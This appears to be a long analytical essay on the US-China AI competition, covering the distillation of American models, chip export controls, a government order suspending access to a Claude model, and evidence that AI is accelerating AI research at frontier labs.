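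Some distillation of American models is undisputed because the researchers who did it published their methods. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one, from April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. How much distillation has contributed to the leading Chinese models remains uncertain. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several.

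The second view seems closer to the truth, at least for R1, since other laboratories reproduced its method without OpenAI's outputs. Later models may depend more on rivals' outputs. The best evidence is reports of delays after American companies made copying harder. Reuters reported in November that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because of better safeguards against distillation (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed its work too. These sources are anonymous, but if they are right, American outputs had been saving both companies noticeable time.

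### What Washington has done

The US government has mostly issued warnings. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, published a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He said this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he conceded that the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable. The State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar.

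Penalties have been slower to arrive. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not added any developer to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, for distillation, though Z.ai was already on the list for other reasons. A House bill on model extraction, H.R. 8283, had still not passed in mid-November, when Hansen (2026) argued for it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

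On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published the findings of a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and they recommended penalties for those responsible. The restrictions on overseas computing that took effect on 19 November may do more to slow Chinese developers, but they limit access only to chips and leave developers able to collect American models' outputs.

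### Defences and what they cost

A developer can hide its model's reasoning and show only the final answer, as OpenAI has done since o1. This removes the most useful training material. A rival can still ask the model to explain its answer, and Anthropic says DeepSeek did something like this, but an explanation written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to work out why the model made a mistake. In October Anthropic also stopped users from editing parts of a conversation's history, according to Zhou, which protects the reasoning but takes away a feature that some developers had legitimate uses for.

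Checking who customers are is hard because resellers can stand between the developer and the real user. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and startups because fraudsters had exploited these accounts most often. These customers are also the least able to deal with extra paperwork.

Detection has to work across many accounts at once, because the February figures average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is not unusual for a business customer. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because coordinated accounts repeatedly sent the same kind of request. A company testing Claude on thousands of similar documents might look much the same, so a stricter detector will probably flag more innocent customers.

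The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A distiller would find this harder to notice than a closed account. But if the suspicion is wrong, a paying customer gets worse answers without knowing it, and a developer known for this could lose the trust of innocent customers.

How well these measures work also depends on what competitors do. When OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot reportedly switched to Google's and Meta's. A student model only needs a teacher that is better than itself, so one strong model with weak protection can undermine much of what other developers do to protect theirs.

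### Keeping the best model back

A developer can protect a model's answers completely by not selling access to them. Anthropic did this for a time with Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected partners in April 2026. It did so because of the danger posed by the model's hacking ability, rather than to prevent distillation, but the restriction also kept would-be copiers from training on the model's answers.

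It isn't clear that withholding Mythos Preview slowed anyone down. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September, only five months later, an American developer found Z.ai's newest open-weight model, GLM-5.3, comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete hacking tools on its own. GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind on Epoch AI's broader hacking score.

One likely reason is that similar abilities were soon on sale elsewhere. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which was nearly as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, in late April. The security agencies say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of the year. If that is true, Z.ai didn't need Mythos Preview. According to a letter quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Anthropic said that the Alibaba campaign, which used Claude, would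 help China reach Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner. Withholding a model therefore works best when no competitor sells a similarly capable one, and among the American leaders that rarely lasts more than a few weeks.

Withholding a model from general release is expensive. At the pace Anthropic replaces its flagships, a model limited to a few partners for two months may reach the market just as something better appears, and until then it brings in little to cover its development costs. A developer can recover some of the value by using the model internally or distilling it into cheaper products. But rivals can buy those products' outputs and train on them, gaining some of the capability the developer withheld.

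### Why students rarely pass their teachers

The original loss function suggests the main limit, since a student that minimizes it perfectly only matches the teacher and also copies its mistakes.

In practice, a student model can do somewhat better than its teacher. If the teacher solves a problem in four attempts out of ten, a developer can train the student on only the four correct answers. The developer can also combine several teachers, taking code from one and mathematics from another. But the developer needs a way to tell which answers are right, which is easy for a program or a sum and much harder for a legal opinion. The method also doesn't help with problems that no teacher ever solves, because there are no correct answers to copy.

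To go further, the student needs reinforcement learning, which lets it find solutions that weren't in the teacher's outputs. Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites on this, thinks good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic says some of the distillers were using Claude to write tasks and grade answers for this training. That saves human labour, but the developer still has to build the practice environments and pay for the compute to run millions of attempts.

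Copying could still plausibly help a follower overtake the leader. If distillation gets it most of the way to the frontier cheaply, it can spend the savings on original research. Epoch AI accepts that catching up makes it easier to overtake the leader later. Chinese developers do produce original work, including DeepSeek's GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A breakthrough as large as reasoning models could put one of them in front.

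Distillation, like other kinds of copying, stops helping once the follower catches up. Suppose it makes each of the follower's chips as useful as three. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can then work as though it had 30 percent, but once it catches up, its effective compute falls back to a tenth of the leader's.

Relying on a teacher may also shape what a follower works on. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who had copied o1's answers warned that too much distillation could stifle innovation and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. MiniMax may have been in that position in early 2026. Anthropic said that when it released a new Claude model during the alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

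## Export controls and the attempt to make a lead last

A follower can catch up with the leader by copying, but it can pull ahead only through its own research, which requires chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep its best AI chips out of China. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments, so it learns more slowly which ideas work. It also has to train smaller models or spend longer training them, and it can serve fewer customers, which reduces its revenue. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026.

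Chip controls slow a follower's own research much more than its copying, because reading a rival's papers or collecting its model's answers takes very little compute. In the toy formula for a settled lag, (1 − *u*/*v*)/δ, they mainly lower *u*, the speed of the follower's own research, and leave the spillover rate δ roughly unchanged. If spillover closes a tenth of the gap each month, even a follower that did no research would settle only ten months behind, so chip controls could not produce a lead of several years unless they also slowed copying. They may slow copying a little, since a developer needs chips to train on what it has copied.

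### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first controls on 7 October 2022, restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with slightly weaker versions that met the limits. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) stopped those sales too, and Nvidia designed an even weaker chip, the H20. A companion rule extended the equipment controls to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend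 on.

In its last week, the Biden administration extended licensing to chip exports worldwide through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

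Policy on individual chips changed even faster. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which in practice stopped sales there. In July it said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

The more powerful H200 followed a similar course. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse licences to sell the H200 to China. From 15 January 2026, BIS would decide case by case. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory had to test them first. The chips travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia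 halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that on 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, even though it had permission.

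The newest rule took effect two days later and is mainly about rented chips. The 2023 rule already required licences for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies operating abroad, and BIS reaffirmed this in May, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still rent time on chips somebody else owned. Now an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

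Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of peak speed adjusted for arithmetic precision. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for chip sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick judged that these countries posed a higher than normal risk of passing chips on, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, although BIS is responsible for export controls.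 *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) describes the administration as divided over Nvidia's foreign sales.

### The compute gap

The tenfold difference in compute spending between Anthropic, a rich American company, and MiniMax and Z.ai, two fairly small Chinese ones, doesn't measure the difference between the two countries, because Alibaba and ByteDance are far larger than MiniMax or Z.ai. Epoch AI notes that the gap between OpenAI and the two smaller Chinese companies is wider still.

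Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this was about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which would still be only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

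Computing power at a single site matters most for a very large training run, which needs its chips close together. Total computing power matters more for experiments and customers' requests, which a developer can spread over many sites. Estimates of China's total are poor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without better information about who uses which chips, the US government cannot tell how its rules are being evaded. H100-equivalents also count only peak speed, which a chip with slow memory or bad software may rarely reach.

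Chinese-made chips are already useful for running models. DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported in December 2026. That relieves the shortage of serving capacity and frees Nvidia chips for training. Training a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips is harder. Meituan says it used a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips to train a trillion-parameter model, though that model was not at the frontier. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

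### Did the controls lengthen the lag?

Critics say the controls failed. A commentary in Lawfare argues that the American lead over China narrowed during three years of tightening restrictions, and that trying to preserve it through export controls may have hastened its loss. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, recalls that in 2022 some experts put the lead at three years or more. By July 2026 it seemed to have shrunk to weeks.

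Neither end of that comparison is reliable. The three-year estimate was a guess, and the estimate of weeks reflected excitement about Kimi K3, which more careful tests placed several months behind. By mid-September K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The Lawfare commentary also cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. But most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter, as Epoch AI points out, and a cheap model can attract a lot of traffic without being the best.

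Since 2023 the measured lag has stayed fairly steady, at around seven months on average. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that this is because the compute gap hasn't changed much either. That is plausible, but there is no way to tell from two nearly constant quantities whether one causes the other. The gap in training compute alone has grown somewhat without an obvious effect on the lag, although those figures are messy because some developers use their compute inefficiently.

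Nobody can observe how far behind Chinese developers would be if they could have bought any chip they wanted. The controls began less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is hardly any earlier period for comparison, and no other country has China's engineers and money but unrestricted access to chips. The rules also changed repeatedly, and chips bought legally under one version still worked under the next.

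The steady lag alone doesn't show how much export controls contributed to it. In the toy formula, with a spillover rate of a tenth a month, a seven-month lag means that the follower's own research runs at 30 percent of the leader's speed. If it would have run at 60 percent with unrestricted chips, the lag would have been four months, and the controls added three. If weaker funding and fewer top researchers would have held it to 30 percent anyway, the controls added nothing to the lag.

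Direct evidence of shortage is more informative. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that other Chinese technology leaders were also lowering expectations. Along with Moonshot's closed subscriptions, these statements suggest that a shortage of chips is holding Chinese developers back and that the lag would probably be shorter without the controls, though they don't show by how much.

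The November rule could be a better test if Chinese developers have been renting a lot of compute, because their models trained after February 2027 should fall further behind. But American developers tightened their defences against distillation at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is the most obvious way around export controls. In 2024, the Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, as part of a wider inquiry into chips diverted to China. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. At a round figure of $40,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, and a third of those would exceed Horinger's entire estimated capacity. Smuggling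 on that scale would seriously weaken the controls. Defenders of the controls can reply that smugglers have to find chips for their buyers one shipment at a time, while American companies order openly and in far larger numbers. But this shows only that some gap between American and Chinese chip supplies would remain, and its size depends on how many chips get through.

Renting chips is easier than smuggling them and, until recently, was often legal. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still pay for time on one abroad. The new limit of about 760 H200s is less than 1 percent of Horinger's capacity, far too little for a frontier training run. A developer could still run experiments or serve customers by spreading the work over many small data centres. The rule counts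 linked data centres as one, which should stop anyone from combining them into a large training cluster. But it applies only if the exporter knows who the customers are, and a Chinese company can hide behind a subsidiary or a reseller.

A third objection is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek has produced several ways of saving compute, including multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to generate an answer. Epoch AI accepts that a shortage may push developers to try risky ideas, whereas a company with a very large training run has more to lose if an untested method fails.

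Epoch AI replies that compute also helps developers find efficient methods, because they have to test whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a big one. Some inventions also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. One of these is the Transformer, the Google design behind nearly all current language models. American companies can also copy DeepSeek's efficient methods, since DeepSeek publishes them. So scarcity might explain why Chinese developers use their chips so efficiently, but it's a poor reason to think they would do worse if they had more chips.

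The most serious long-term objection is that controls help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor from the Chinese market. Every developer that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips gives the company money and helps it find faults in its software. According to Technopolis News, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States.

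Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, though. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which implies that it produces roughly 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028 the memory gap should narrow to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, leaving it about 100 times ahead. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply that year, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Software is another obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

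The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that selling H200s to China would be a mistake. Three million of them in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That is the equivalent of 37 Horingers, so it would matter, but it is an extreme case. Under the January rule's cap, Nvidia could send three million only after shipping six million to American customers.

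Selling chips to China might slow Huawei less than Huang hoped, since China's leaders want self-reliance in technology whether or not Washington allows the sales. The case for the controls is therefore fairly strong over the next two or three years and weaker after that. Epoch AI likewise doubts that China will narrow the gap much over those years but is far less sure about the longer run.

### Controlling the models

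Chip controls don't stop a rival from using the leader's models. The January 2025 rule that the Trump administration declined to enforce would have restricted some of those models too. It covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS formally removed that control in November 2026.

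On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export law to order Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The department's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other models on sale, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

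The order also raised the legal question of whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Claude a question sees only the answer, not the weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that the answers are as good as the technology because they can be used for distillation. The essay replies that a programmer can also, with great effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't count giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found the government's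 authority more plausible but the facts unclear.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. Access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was Anthropic's flagship for 84 days and was unavailable for 19 of them. The suspension also left Moonshot only about two and a half weeks to collect Fable 5's answers before launching Kimi K3, so those answers are even less likely to have contributed much to the model.

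In principle, restricting access to models could lengthen a lead more than restricting chips, because it directly hinders copying. But the June order left GPT-5.5 on sale, so a follower could learn from that model instead. Cutting off the leader's customers also reduces the income that pays for its research. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

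The government has continued to influence releases by other means. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, at the government's request. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 Sol on general sale on 9 July, about two weeks after confirming the restriction. In August the administration reportedly finished an unpublished "voluntary framework" for frontier models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only.

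## Whether AI-driven research makes leads compound

Export controls are meant to lengthen a lead by slowing the follower. A lead could also grow without government help if being ahead lets a developer move faster. Economists studied this possibility long before anyone used AI models for AI research.

### When followers give up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, modeled two firms competing for a patent that only the first to finish will get. Research costs money, and the firm with more experience is more likely to make the discovery. If each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, even a tiny head start can settle the race. The leader can match any extra effort, so the follower expects to lose and quits to save money, which allows the leader to slow down.

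A follower has reason to stay in the race only if it can leapfrog the leader, meaning get in front before the leader has time to respond. It might do this by working unobserved for a while or by getting lucky at an intermediate stage of the research. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), which gave luck a larger role, found that the leader tries harder than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Koubi later found the same pattern in weapons races. A lead can therefore grow simply because the follower spends less than the leader.

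So whether followers give up depends on how much of the prize goes to the winner, how much luck can change the order, and how soon the leader notices a challenge. Followers in AI have better reasons to continue than the firms in these theoretical models. A developer in fifth place can still sell cheap AI models, and China's government may want its own even if they lose money. A breakthrough like reasoning models can also bring a follower much closer within months.

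Secrecy can help either the leader or the follower, so its effect is harder to assess. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, secrecy keeps the follower in the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers AI firms that can hide a new capability until they deploy it. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds.

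### Models that help build models

To improve AI software, a developer needs researchers who think of ideas and write code, and compute to test the ideas. A model that can write the code, run the experiments and suggest what to try next adds to the supply of researchers. If it helps produce a better model, that model can contribute more to the next one.

The outcome depends on whether this extra help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists describe this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much a developer can get out of a given amount of compute.

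Suppose AI does all the research and the developer's stock of chips is fixed. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is above 1, each is quicker than the last, and progress accelerates until something else limits it. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

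| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 17 months | 48 months | 136 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.3 months |

Nobody has measured *r* well for frontier AI. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, used evidence of how efficiency had responded to research in fields such as computer vision, and concluded that it pointed to a value above 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Later that year Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They thought full automation of AI research would probably fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, but gave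 only about a 20 percent chance of fitting more than ten years into that time.

That range includes both rapid acceleration and a near standstill. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in it on a logarithmic scale, it has about a 58 percent chance of exceeding 1.

Even a high *r* would not make a lead last longer by itself. If two developers have the same chips and the same *r*, learn nothing from each other, and start seven months apart, the follower will reach every milestone seven months after the leader, however much both accelerate. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, each doubling takes it ten times as long, and it falls further behind whether *r* is above or below 1. So *r* determines whether the frontier accelerates, but the length of the lead depends much more on how unequal the developers' chip supplies are and how much the follower can copy.

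### A constant lag and a growing gap

A follower that stays seven months behind an accelerating leader still loses ground in capability, as the ECI scores showed. The size of the loss is easiest to see in the time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete in half of its attempts. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the model is usually several times faster. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

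GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it did not have an even chance at every task of that length. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every six and a half months over the whole period it studied, and about every four months since 2023. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The time horizon of the best public models had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, though the later figure comes from a new set of harder tasks.

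If horizons double every *D* months and the follower is *L* months behind, the leader can do tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long as the follower can. With a seven-month lag, that factor is 2 if horizons double every seven months and about 3.8 if they double every 3.6 months. When the leader reaches 27 hours, the follower is at 13 or 14 hours in the slower case and 7 in the faster one.

This comparison uses METR's doubling times, which are more reliable than its estimates of the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which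 would bias the doubling time.

Gan's model of the period in which AI takes over AI research is a more extreme example. Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With the same compute, research goes ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. In the illustrative calibration, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half of the scale and about three for the second.

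A developer six months behind at the start of that climb is 0.06 behind on the scale. If it stays exactly six months behind, it will be at about 0.29 when the leader reaches 1, so the gap will be about 0.71, or about twelve times as large.

Copying doesn't prevent this. In the earlier toy calculation, a follower that did no research of its own but closed a tenth of the capability gap each month settled ten months behind a leader moving at constant speed. If the leader's speed instead grows at a rate *g* each month, the lag settles at

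ln(1 + *g*/δ)/*g*

where δ is still the share of the gap that copying closes each month. For a leader whose speed doubles every year, this comes to about eight months. The follower is two months closer in time, yet the gap in capability doubles every year. The calculation is generous to the follower, since it assumes that copying keeps up however large the gap gets.

A compounding lead can mean a growing gap, a growing lag, or both. If two sides are about to use their best models against each other, the gap matters more than the lag.

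### Signs of acceleration in late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for the work free of charge.

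METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 90 percent is 72 percent, so on this guess AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

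Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, which suggests it thinks rivals could copy some of what it has learned.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. But developers also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Allowing for that extra compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below half.

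Tadepalli's argument is plausible, but it relies on what Anthropic had an incentive to do, while METR saw at least some of the company's internal data. The two estimates also depend partly on how one assigns credit. If a company buys more chips for experiments because AI has given its researchers more to test, one could reasonably attribute the resulting progress to the chips or the AI.

The pace of progress can roughly double without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that the top score on its index began rising about 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Chinese models' average lag stayed at about seven months through that change, so the much faster pace did not visibly lengthen it.

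It's also unclear whether the findings at Anthropic show a lead compounding. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. If leads compound, one would expect a developer to speed up more than its rivals. But METR offered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic also did not have the best public model in October 2025, when the speed-up began. Google and OpenAI alternated in the lead until June 2026, so Anthropic may have been a follower that accelerated past the leaders.

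Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that AI had not significantly sped up its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

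About six weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind told an interviewer that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon in the meantime, so both statements could be true. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured trend.

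### What the agents can do unaided

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the individual research tasks researchers gave them that would have taken a person two to four hours. The figure was 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

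Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so these percentages are hard to compare over time. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the improvement if researchers hand over harder work as the models improve, and overstates it if they learn to avoid tasks the agents fail at.

Agents do much worse at real research than METR's benchmark results might suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time. The lengths estimated from METR's trend were 33 times what OpenAI saw internally and 41 times what Google saw. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

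Some of the difference arises because METR's tasks are, by its own description, self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score, while a company's researchers have to deal with old code, colleagues and vague goals. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

Agents seem weakest at deciding what research to do. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks. The calculation with *r* assumes that AI supplies all the research, which it cannot do until models can choose good experiments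 as well as run them.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Less than three months later, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

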